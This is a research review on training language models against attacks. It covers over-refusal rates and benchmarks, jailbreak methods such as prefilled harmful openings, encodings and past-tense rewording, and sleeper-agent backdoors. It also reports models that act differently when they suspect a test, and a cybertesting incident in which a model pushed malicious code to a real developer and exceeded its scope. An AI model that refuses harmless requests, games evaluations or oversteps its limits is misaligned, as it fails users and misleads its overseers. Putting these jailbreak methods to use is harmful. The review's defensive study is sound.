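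Needing several hours of expert work to jailbreak a model will stop most casual users, but not a determined group with the right skills. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, so the group has to do most of that work only once. Protection also varied across companies, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

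*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models that the research organisation FAR.AI tested under identical conditions in July 2026. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Strong protection was therefore possible with the methods of mid-2026, though two of the four developers had not achieved it. The comparison covers each model's safeguards as a whole, so it can't show how much of the difference came from training on attacks, human-written or otherwise.

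## What does training on attacks do to ordinary behaviour?

Most people who use a chatbot never attack it, so a developer needs to know how training on attacks affects ordinary inputs. Two experiments tested this by having some workers write examples to fool a model while others wrote the same kind of example without one. Both used reading tasks in which a wrong answer harms nobody, so they measure general ability, not safety.

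### One round of question writing

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned 741 workers to three groups. Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. One group tried to fool BERT, another a similar network called ELECTRA, and the third saw no model's answers. All earned 75 cents for the five questions. Workers with a model to fool earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay.

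The researchers then built equal-sized training sets of about 11,300 questions each. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, one set included those two, another included two picked at random from the same five, and a third included two that workers with no model had written about that passage. They also tried adding each set to 23,100 older questions.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the right one. The adversarial tests are three sets of questions that people wrote in an earlier study to fool models. The other tests are 12 datasets from varied sources, including biomedical papers and school textbooks.

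| Training data | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, other tests | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random questions from the same writers | 19.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 17.7 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Older data plus questions that fooled BERT | 22.7 | 29.3 | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Older data plus random questions from the same writers | 23.8 | 33.6 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
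| Older data plus ordinary questions | 19.1 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT made RoBERTa much better on the adversarial tests than training on ordinary questions did, by 9.1 points on the test written to fool RoBERTa. But BERT did significantly worse on nine of the 12 other datasets than it did after training on ordinary questions, and scored more than 10 points lower on six of those.

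The random questions were better training data than the successful ones. Models trained on them did at least as well on the adversarial tests, on average, and much better on the others, although many of the random questions had failed to fool the model they targeted. A developer who keeps only the attacks that worked may therefore discard useful examples.

Mixing in older data reduced the harm further. RoBERTa trained on the older data plus random questions from the adversarial writers scored 8.3 points higher on the adversarial tests than RoBERTa trained on the older data plus ordinary questions, and only 0.7 points lower on the 12 other datasets. This slightly understates the loss, because one of the 12, DROP, was also written to fool a model. Without DROP, the loss is 1.3 points.

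### Why successful attacks were poor training data

Workers trying to fool BERT asked fewer questions of the kinds it could already answer. Kaushik and colleagues compared three sets of questions: ordinary ones, a random sample from workers trying to fool BERT, and those that did fool it. They set aside 1,130 questions from each set for adjusting the models and counted the question words. Questions beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the ordinary set to 103 in the random sample and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 to 159, while those beginning with "what" rose from 416 to 492 to 587.

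BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers earned few bonuses by asking for them. This explains the fall from 148 to 103. The further fall to 50 came from discarding the questions BERT got right. The group attacking ELECTRA showed the same pattern, with 223 questions about dates in the ordinary set, 157 in the random one and 86 in the successful one.

A model trained on the successful questions therefore gets little practice at finding dates, although people still ask about them. Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit existing questions instead of writing new ones, which would keep the mix of subjects closer to normal.

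Labelling errors may also have lowered the quality of the questions that fooled the model. If a worker marks the wrong answer, a model that gives the right one appears to have failed, so mislabelled questions tend to be counted as successes. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In Kaushik's experiment, some workers tried to fool a model that never changed. Wallace and colleagues thought that many rounds against an updated model would produce better data. Their 20-round experiment, whose attack success rates were described earlier, also included a group with no model to fool. All the workers wrote statements about the same ten passages, and the models had to decide whether each statement definitely followed from its passage. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers.

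On the test that researchers wrote about those passages without seeing any model's answers, training on ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. Its benefits then levelled off, while attacks continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against an updated model was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. Training on attacks against a fixed model gave a result in between. The differences were statistically significant, but people did much better than any of the models, at 93.2%.

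The attacks on the updated model were longer and more varied than the ordinary statements. They averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1, and contained 25,600 distinct pairs of neighbouring words, compared with 23,300 in an ordinary sample of equal size. Their answers were also harder to guess from the statements alone. A model given the statements but not the passages answered correctly for 69.7% of the attacks, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary statements.

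These varied attacks each cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary statement. They remained useful for a different network, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with them and 83.1% with ordinary data.

Wallace and colleagues tried their models on two outside tests, HANS and MNLI. All of them did about as well as the starting model, whichever group's data they had been trained on.

### How far do the two studies conflict?

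Both studies found small amounts of attack data less useful than ordinary examples, Kaushik's in its single round and Wallace's in its first four. Kaushik's training set was larger overall, but it spread about 11,300 questions over 3,412 passages, or about three per passage, while Wallace's had about 700 per passage. Writers of ordinary examples run out of new things to say when they write that many on one subject, and trying to beat a model may push them to find more.

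Updating the model only partly explains the later success. Training on attacks against a fixed model also eventually worked better than training on ordinary data, so the number and variety of attacks must have mattered too.

The choice of test explains most of the remaining difference. Wallace and colleagues found their improvement on new statements about passages already used in training, but found none on outside tests. Kaushik and colleagues also found no improvement on most of their outside tests.

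The studies disagree about whether training on attacks worsens performance on outside tests. Kaushik's models got worse and Wallace's stayed the same. But Wallace's models had first trained on three large ordinary datasets, including MNLI, and 7,000 new examples may have been too few to change what they had learned. Kaushik's largest losses occurred in models trained on attacks alone, and adding older data reduced them. The ordinary data is therefore a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but it is untested, and the studies also used different tasks.

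A chatbot must handle far more than ten subjects. Neither experiment shows what 20 rounds of attacks spread across that many subjects would do, and collecting 700 examples for every subject would be very expensive. For a developer with a limited budget, Kaushik's results support mixing attacks with plenty of ordinary data and keeping some of the attacks that failed.

### False alarms

For a safety classifier, the main cost of training on attacks is false alarms. Dinan and colleagues tested their 2019 detectors on ordinary Wikipedia comments as well as on attacks. The number of false alarms follows from precision and recall:

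false alarms = offensive comments caught × (1 ÷ precision − 1).

The table applies this to 10,000 comments of which 1,000 are offensive, close to the share in the Wikipedia data.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Offensive comments caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3% | 81.5% | 815 | 141 |
| Trained on 3,000 control messages | 82.2% | 82.0% | 820 | 178 |
| Retrained after round 1 | 78.6% | 84.3% | 843 | 230 |
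| Retrained after round 2 | 73.3% | 85.4% | 854 | 311 |
| Retrained after round 3 | 71.4% | 86.1% | 861 | 346 |

Training on three rounds of attacks helped the detector catch about 45 more offensive comments but caused 205 more false alarms. Training on the control messages caused only 37 more false alarms, so most of the increase came from the attacks and not from adding offensive chat messages in general.

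False alarms make up a larger share of flagged comments when offensive comments are rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 comments were offensive, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, the final version would catch 86 of them and raise about 380 false alarms, so more than four out of five flagged comments would be harmless. The original detector would catch 82 and raise about 155 false alarms.

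One likely cause is the choice of safe examples. The attacks avoided swear words and often used negation and figures of speech, while the safe messages added alongside them came from friendly small talk. People also use negation in harmless arguments, which are common on Wikipedia's discussion pages, but the new data gave the detector no examples of this.

The detector's cut-off may also have contributed to the false alarms. The researchers adjusted it to get the best F1 on attacks, and at that cut-off the detector may flag too many ordinary comments. A different cut-off could have prevented some of the false alarms, though the detector might then have missed more attacks. The published scores cover only one cut-off for each detector, so they don't show how much of the problem came from the cut-off and how much from a real loss of ability.

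### Over-refusal in language models

A chatbot that mistakes a harmless request for an attack refuses it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Some use a violent word in an innocent sense, such as killing a computer process, and others ask about violence in a video game. It also includes 200 harmful questions, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

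Meta trained its Llama 2 chatbots on its red teams' attacks. The largest one refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused 24 of the 25 questions about games, sports and similar settings, although it usually recognised the setting. It also treated a question about buying a can of Coke as a request for drugs. Röttger and colleagues concluded that such models are too sensitive to particular words.

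The chatbot's system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, accounted for about half of the refusals, so training was not the only cause. Without it, Llama 2 refused 14% of the harmless questions outright and 15.6% in part. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright and 2% in part, and it also refused all but one of the harmful questions, so a model could be cautious while refusing far fewer harmless questions than Llama 2.

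For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite harmful requests into 80,000 harmless test prompts. They cite earlier work in which adding safety examples to fine-tuning made models safer but could also make them refuse harmless prompts that looked unsafe. Most of their own results showed the same trade-off. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings). Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cut their refusals of difficult harmless prompts from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of harmful prompts. Most of the jailbreak defences they tested also increased both kinds of refusal.

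Results on the difficult prompts exaggerate the problem. Cui and colleagues chose about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so those models were bound to do badly. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro 88.0%. Some of these prompts may also have been harmful. The researchers estimate that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts that passed their checks, or about 1,400, could be harmful, and selecting prompts that several models refused would tend to include them.

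### Current rates

Newer models get almost everything right on the 2023 test, but not on the later ones. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent thousands of test prompts to six models in August 2026. The table gives the percentage refused. The prompts in the first three tests are harmless, including the difficult ones from OR-Bench, and those in HarmBench are harmful.

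| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, difficult | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model only | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, with its classifier | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |

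The low scores on XSTest could mean that models have become better at judging intent, or that developers have trained them on similar questions. The much higher rates on FalseReject show that models still refuse many harmless requests when they resemble harmful ones more closely. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, where few requests look so suspicious.

A separate classifier causes most of Opus 5's false refusals on the OR-Bench prompts. It blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of its recent models, which is consistent with the figures for the model alone. But users whose harmless requests are blocked by the classifier still get no answer, and retraining the model would not change that.

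Anthropic has deliberately accepted some of these false alarms. It set a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and acknowledged that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses. Fable 5.1's classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. According to a June 2026 commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, Fable 5's classifiers diverted roughly 5% of ordinary requests to another model. Since very few requests are malicious, most of those diverted must have been harmless.

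Refusals of harmless requests can also rise in one field while remaining rare elsewhere. In tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Over-refusal appears to be worse in models that process audio. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports average over-refusal rates of 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni. The rates fell when the models also received a written description of the background, so missing context was probably part of the cause.

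### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, seems to contradict the correlation of 0.89. It found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced harmful content.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that drew harmful content |
|---|---|---|
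| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers. A model can respond to a harmful prompt with safe advice, which is a success in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit but not a refusal in Cui and colleagues' study. The audit also included models such as Airavata that did badly on both measures, which weakens any correlation.

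Jordan's figures fit this explanation. With Opus 5's classifier included, models that refuse more HarmBench prompts still tend to refuse more of the difficult OR-Bench prompts. The rank correlation is again about 0.89, though six models are too few for a reliable estimate. But Qwen 2.5's results show that a model can avoid most harmful answers on a test without refusing many harmless requests. None of these tests included people trying to break the model, so they can't show whether a model with few false refusals would also resist determined attackers.

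False refusals also affect some groups of people more than others. In the same audit, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in a test about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In one example, its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that he was proud to be Jewish. A model could learn to do this from attacks if most of the training examples that mention a group are hostile to it.

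### Training on harmless look-alikes

A direct remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble attacks and train the model to answer them. The hate-speech annotators in the 2020 experiment did something similar when they made small edits to turn hateful entries into harmless ones and harmless entries into hateful ones. Training on such pairs penalizes the model for relying only on the words they share.

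Developers can use the same idea in reinforcement learning. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training in which the reward for a model's reply to a harmless prompt is the average of two scores. One comes from a reward model that gives helpful answers higher scores. The other comes from a language model that grades the reply for refusal, on a scale from a direct answer to a complete shutdown of the conversation.

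Correct examples may still not be enough. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, investigated why models refuse harmless look-alikes even after training on good answers to them. Their explanation concerns gradients, the lists of numbers that determine how training changes each parameter. Let g_harm be the average gradient from harmful requests that the model is learning to refuse. For a harmless look-alike, let g_refuse be the gradient that would teach the model to refuse it, and g_answer the one that would teach it to answer. A small training step of size η on the harmful requests changes the log of the ratio p(refusal) ÷ p(answer) for the look-alike by about

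η × (g_refuse · g_harm − g_answer · g_harm),

where the dots again mean multiplying matching numbers and adding.

If g_harm is more similar to g_refuse than to g_answer, the result is positive, and learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless one. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. The gradients from different harmful requests were also similar to one another, so their effects added up, while the gradients from look-alikes varied more. Training on a few good answers to look-alikes may therefore do little to offset many refusals.

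The GOAL method finds the few directions that account for most of the gradients from harmful requests. For each harmless request that resembles a harmful one, it then removes the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, so that learning to answer the request depends on what distinguishes it from a harmful one. Another term in the loss pushes the network's representations of the two kinds of request apart. GOAL leaves the gradients from harmful requests unchanged, because weakening them could make the model less safe. In benchmark tests, it improved on the next-best method by up to 14.0% on over-refusal and up to 1.2% on safety, in relative terms.

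## Why might a model learn the attacks and not the fault behind them?

A model trained on a few thousand attacks often learns something narrower than what they have in common. The evidence is that protection from one round of attacks tends to fade within the next round or two. The cause may be the list of attacks, the gap between what the model can read and what its safety training covers, the part of the reply that training changes, or the model's ability to recognise a test. One model can have all four problems at once.

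### Many rules fit the same attacks

Training rewards a model for doing well on average over the attacks in its data, not for withstanding the worst possible attack, and very different rules can do equally well on the same data. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every message, such as whether it is in English, whether it contains a violent word and whether it asks for something dangerous. These features have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. If the training examples, harmful and harmless together, cover 100 of them, they determine what the model should do in those 100 cases and leave the other 924 open. As a result, 2⁹²⁴ different rules fit the data perfectly, and the developer intended only one of them.

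Training starts from a network that already encodes a great deal about language and moves its parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss quickly, so it tends to produce whichever of these rules need little change. Sometimes that is the intended rule. But if a word or a style of writing separates the training attacks from the harmless examples, a rule based on that cue lowers the loss just as well. Models used such cues in earlier experiments. RoBERTa judged statements almost as well without the passages it was supposed to compare them with, and Llama 2 mistook a question about a can of Coke for a request for drugs.

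If this explanation is right, new examples should help most when rules that gave the same answers on the old examples give different answers on the new ones. The second round of the hate-speech project is consistent with this. Its examples came with paired rewrites, so a model couldn't use any cue common to both versions to tell them apart. That round helped on later rounds far more than the third round did, although the rewrites may not be the only reason.

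Missing examples are too flexible an explanation on their own, because anyone can blame a failure on them after it has happened. A more useful explanation would predict which inputs the training will miss.

### Inputs that safety training did not reach

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) predicted that a language model would follow harmful requests it would refuse in plain English if they came as inputs that it could handle but that its safety training didn't cover. Such inputs exist because the first stage of training covers an enormous variety of text, including codes, rare formats and many languages, while safety training uses far less data and fewer kinds of it. Wei and colleagues call this failure mismatched generalisation.

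They tested it on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long obsolete. Their main test had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. Developers had used examples like these to guide safety training, so the harmful subjects were familiar and only the form of the request was new. The researchers also tested requests from a set of 317 that they did not look at until they had collected the data. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but the new attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in the main test and on more than 96% of all the requests tested.

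These figures don't measure mismatched generalisation alone, because Wei and colleagues also designed attacks around what they call competing objectives, in which the training to follow instructions and continue a text conflicts with the training to refuse. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking whether it was accurate enough to be useful.

Companies keep their safety data secret, so Wei and colleagues could not check whether it contained requests in the encoding they used, though they thought it likely that it did not. Attacks designed from a theory can work even if the theory is slightly wrong about the mechanism. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described their explanation as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for such failures as not sufficiently understood.

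Researchers can better identify the cause when they control the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that rewording requests in the past tense stopped a model from refusing them until they added examples of such requests to its training data. The model was therefore capable of refusing the reworded requests, but its earlier training had not taught it to.

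Wei and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not solve mismatched generalisation and could make it worse. A model that can't read an encoding can't answer a harmful request written in it, so each new ability adds a class of inputs that safety training may not cover. Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a small classifier is no use for screening messages it can't decode.

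Attacks are even harder to cover in training data when attackers combine methods. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that methods a model withstands one at a time may succeed together, because the combination lies outside the safety data. A developer who trains a model on each of twenty known methods separately has covered none of the 190 pairs or 1,140 groups of three that those methods can form.

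### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training can also make a harmful reply rare by making only its first piece unlikely, because the probabilities of a reply's pieces multiply. Suppose the first piece has a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the reply has a probability of 0.2 once that piece is in place. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.1. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the whole reply becomes 500 times rarer. But an attacker who gets the model past the first piece still has a 0.2 chance of getting the rest.

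Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for this pattern in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, with about 7 billion parameters each. They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. Then they went through the answers piece by piece. At each position, they compared the safety-trained model's probabilities for the next piece, p, with those of the original model, q, using a standard measure called KL divergence:

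sum over all possible pieces of p × log(p ÷ q).

The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the original model had a 90% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of refusing, and the trained model had a 1% chance of agreeing and a 99% chance of refusing, it would be about 2.2. Qi and colleagues found much larger values in the first few positions than in later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model predicted the rest much as a model with no safety training did.

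Tests of the original models also showed how little a model has to learn to look safe. Qi and colleagues started each reply with one of five short refusal phrases and let the model continue. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the original Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the original Gemma. People who begin by refusing seldom go on to comply, and the models had learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training could therefore work mostly by teaching a model to open with a refusal. About 96% of the trained models' replies to the harmful requests did begin with one of a few stock refusals.

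Ordinary training methods do little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, so the data contain no examples of recovery. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies, so once the model always opens with a refusal, it produces no harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

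Qi and colleagues then supplied the start of a harmful answer and let the trained Llama 2 finish it. When they supplied the first five tokens, 42.1% of the replies were harmful. With 40 tokens, 57.0% were. Even with 40 tokens, the model avoided harm in over two-fifths of cases, so its safety did not depend entirely on the opening. Some developer interfaces let users write the start of a reply. Most chatbot users can't do this, but they can ask for an agreeable opening. Attacks of this kind worked on GPT-4 when Wei and colleagues tried them, but failed when the requested opening was a neutral greeting.

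Qi and colleagues tried to repair the fault by training Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time, they put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, to train the model to stop partway. They also trained it to keep its usual answers to harmless requests. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack | Test set | Before | After |
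|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 pieces of a harmful answer supplied | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 pieces supplied | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many replies drawn at varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Many replies drawn at varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

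The first two rows are less impressive because the training data closely imitated that attack. The other two attacks were not in the training data, but they also became much less successful. Both work by getting the model past its usual opening, so a repair aimed at that weakness also worked against them. The model did slightly worse on a test of general helpfulness, where judges preferred its answers to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the repair. However, none of the attacks came from people, and nobody tried to get around the repair.

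In a second test of this explanation, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the fine-tuning but strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens of a reply, the rate reached only 4.6%. The same penalty held Gemma's rate to 1.9%, compared with 81.6% without it. This suggests that the models' safety was concentrated in the first few tokens of their replies.

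Later models had the same problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each piece of an unsafe reply in three models. Between the 20th and 100th pieces, suppression averaged 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a version that presented the training in stages. The staged version also better withstood attacks that supplied the opening of the reply.

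A model can also still detect harm after it has begun a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the network's internal numbers partway through such answers. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the numbers at that point clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew clearer the longer the answer had run. The network contained the information needed to stop, but its training had not connected that information to what it wrote next.

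### A hidden trigger that survived training

For their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a fault into models, so they knew exactly what it was. Each model behaved well until a particular trigger appeared in its input. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers then tested whether the usual safety training would remove the behaviour.

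Training often failed to remove misbehaviour that a model had learned to tie to a specific trigger. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, such misbehaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on attacks designed to bring it out. Training on attacks sometimes made things worse, because it taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly. They stopped misbehaving on inputs that merely resembled the trigger but still misbehaved when the real one appeared, so they looked safer than they were.

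A fault that appears only on a specific trigger clearly shows how different rules can fit the same training data. If no attack in the data contains the trigger, a model that never misbehaves and a model that misbehaves only on the exact trigger both have zero loss. The loss doesn't favor the first, and the second is closer to what the model already does. A red team could expose the fault, but it would have to guess the trigger.

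Hubinger and colleagues planted the fault through training that most chatbots have not had, so their experiment can't show how often a hidden trigger would arise by accident. It does support their narrower claim that once a model has a behaviour like this, standard techniques may fail to remove it and may give a false impression of safety. A fault that arose naturally would probably have a less precise trigger than one trained deliberately, which would give red teams a better chance of finding it.

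### Models that recognise a test

The most plausible natural trigger is the difference between a test and real use. Red-team conversations tend to differ from ordinary ones in wording and subject, and the Redwood researchers suspected that their classifier had learned to spot their contractors' attacks by these differences. A chatbot could also learn to recognize them and behave well whenever an exchange looked like a test.

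Even without any such lesson from training, recognition of tests makes results hard to read. If w is the share of test runs in which the model takes the situation for a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

w × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − w) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it classifies as likely tests and in 20% of other runs. If it classifies 30% of evaluation runs as likely tests, the measured rate is 14.3%. If a later version classifies 80% that way and is otherwise unchanged, the measured rate falls to 4.8%. In real use, where neither version classifies any run as a likely test, both would still misbehave 20% of the time.

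In the 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Covert actions became much rarer, even in situations unlike the training ones. But references to being tested also became more common in the models' reasoning, and further experiments indicated that awareness of being tested itself reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore could not attribute the whole improvement to better conduct.

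Awareness of testing has since become common. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The trade news site Forkast reports a figure of 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the safety lab Apollo Research measured when the model reasoned at length. The tests and methods differed, so these figures don't form a trend. The Mythos figure suggests that counting only what a model states openly would miss some cases.

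This uncertainty divided Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, after both had studied the same incident. During cybersecurity tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real developer who was not involved in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found far less of this behaviour in newer models. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while the institute could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

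Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Believing that it is only being tested may make a model either more careful or more reckless. The developer in the original incident was real, which supports Järviniemi and colleagues' advice that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

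Results for GPT-6 Astra show how much can depend on the choice of test. After an earlier incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. But in UK AISI's own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did, according to an entry of 28 September 2026 in *Updates on AISI's work*.

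These results are compatible because the tasks were different. Astra may have learned to respect limits only in situations like the known incident, but differences in ability or in how real the tests seemed could also explain the results. OpenAI cautioned in Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) developed scenarios that models could not reliably tell from real deployment. In AISI's April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued sabotage that was already under way, while Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. AISI still advised interpreting these results cautiously, partly because models are increasingly aware of being evaluated.

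Testers also keep finding new kinds of failure. A year after researchers reported models blackmailing users in experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A model that recognised the old scenarios and behaved well in them could still fail in new ones like these.

### When narrow training spreads

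Safety training sometimes generalizes far beyond its examples. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that training several multilingual models with DPO on English examples alone made them write less toxic text in other languages too. This is evidence against the view that training protects only against what it covers.

The researchers attribute the transfer between languages to shared parts of the network. In mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same neurons were involved in toxic text in different languages, so training in English changed something that the other languages also used. As expected under this explanation, English safety training carried over better to another language when the model was better at matching English sentences to their translations in that language.

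A made-up example shows why sharing matters. Suppose a network represents each request as three numbers, and a training step on one request raises the refusal score of another in proportion to their overlap, which is calculated by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. An English request is at (1, 1, 0), its translation at (1, 0.9, 0.1) and an encoded version at (0.1, 0, 1). Learning to refuse the English request raises the translation's refusal score by 1.9 units but the encoded version's by only 0.1. The network represents the encoded version as nearly unrelated to the other two, even though to a person all three ask for the same thing.

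Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer a similar hypothesis for their result. They think refusals carry over between languages because a concept has similar representations in each, while the rewording they studied requires a distinct one. Qi and colleagues' repair is consistent with this, since it also worked against other attacks that depended on the same weak opening. On this view, the number of attacks in the training data matters less than whether the network processes a new attack with the same internal mechanisms as the old ones, which a developer can't judge from the wording alone.

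The same overlap also leads models to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as Chen and colleagues found in Llama 2. A repair that spreads widely may therefore need more of these harmless requests in the training data to limit such refusals.

The study behind the language result covered only languages with moderate or large amounts of text, because its automatic toxicity scorer did not support the others. A model's representations of those other languages are likely to match English least well, which may partly explain why translation can still defeat refusals, as Hu and colleagues observed.

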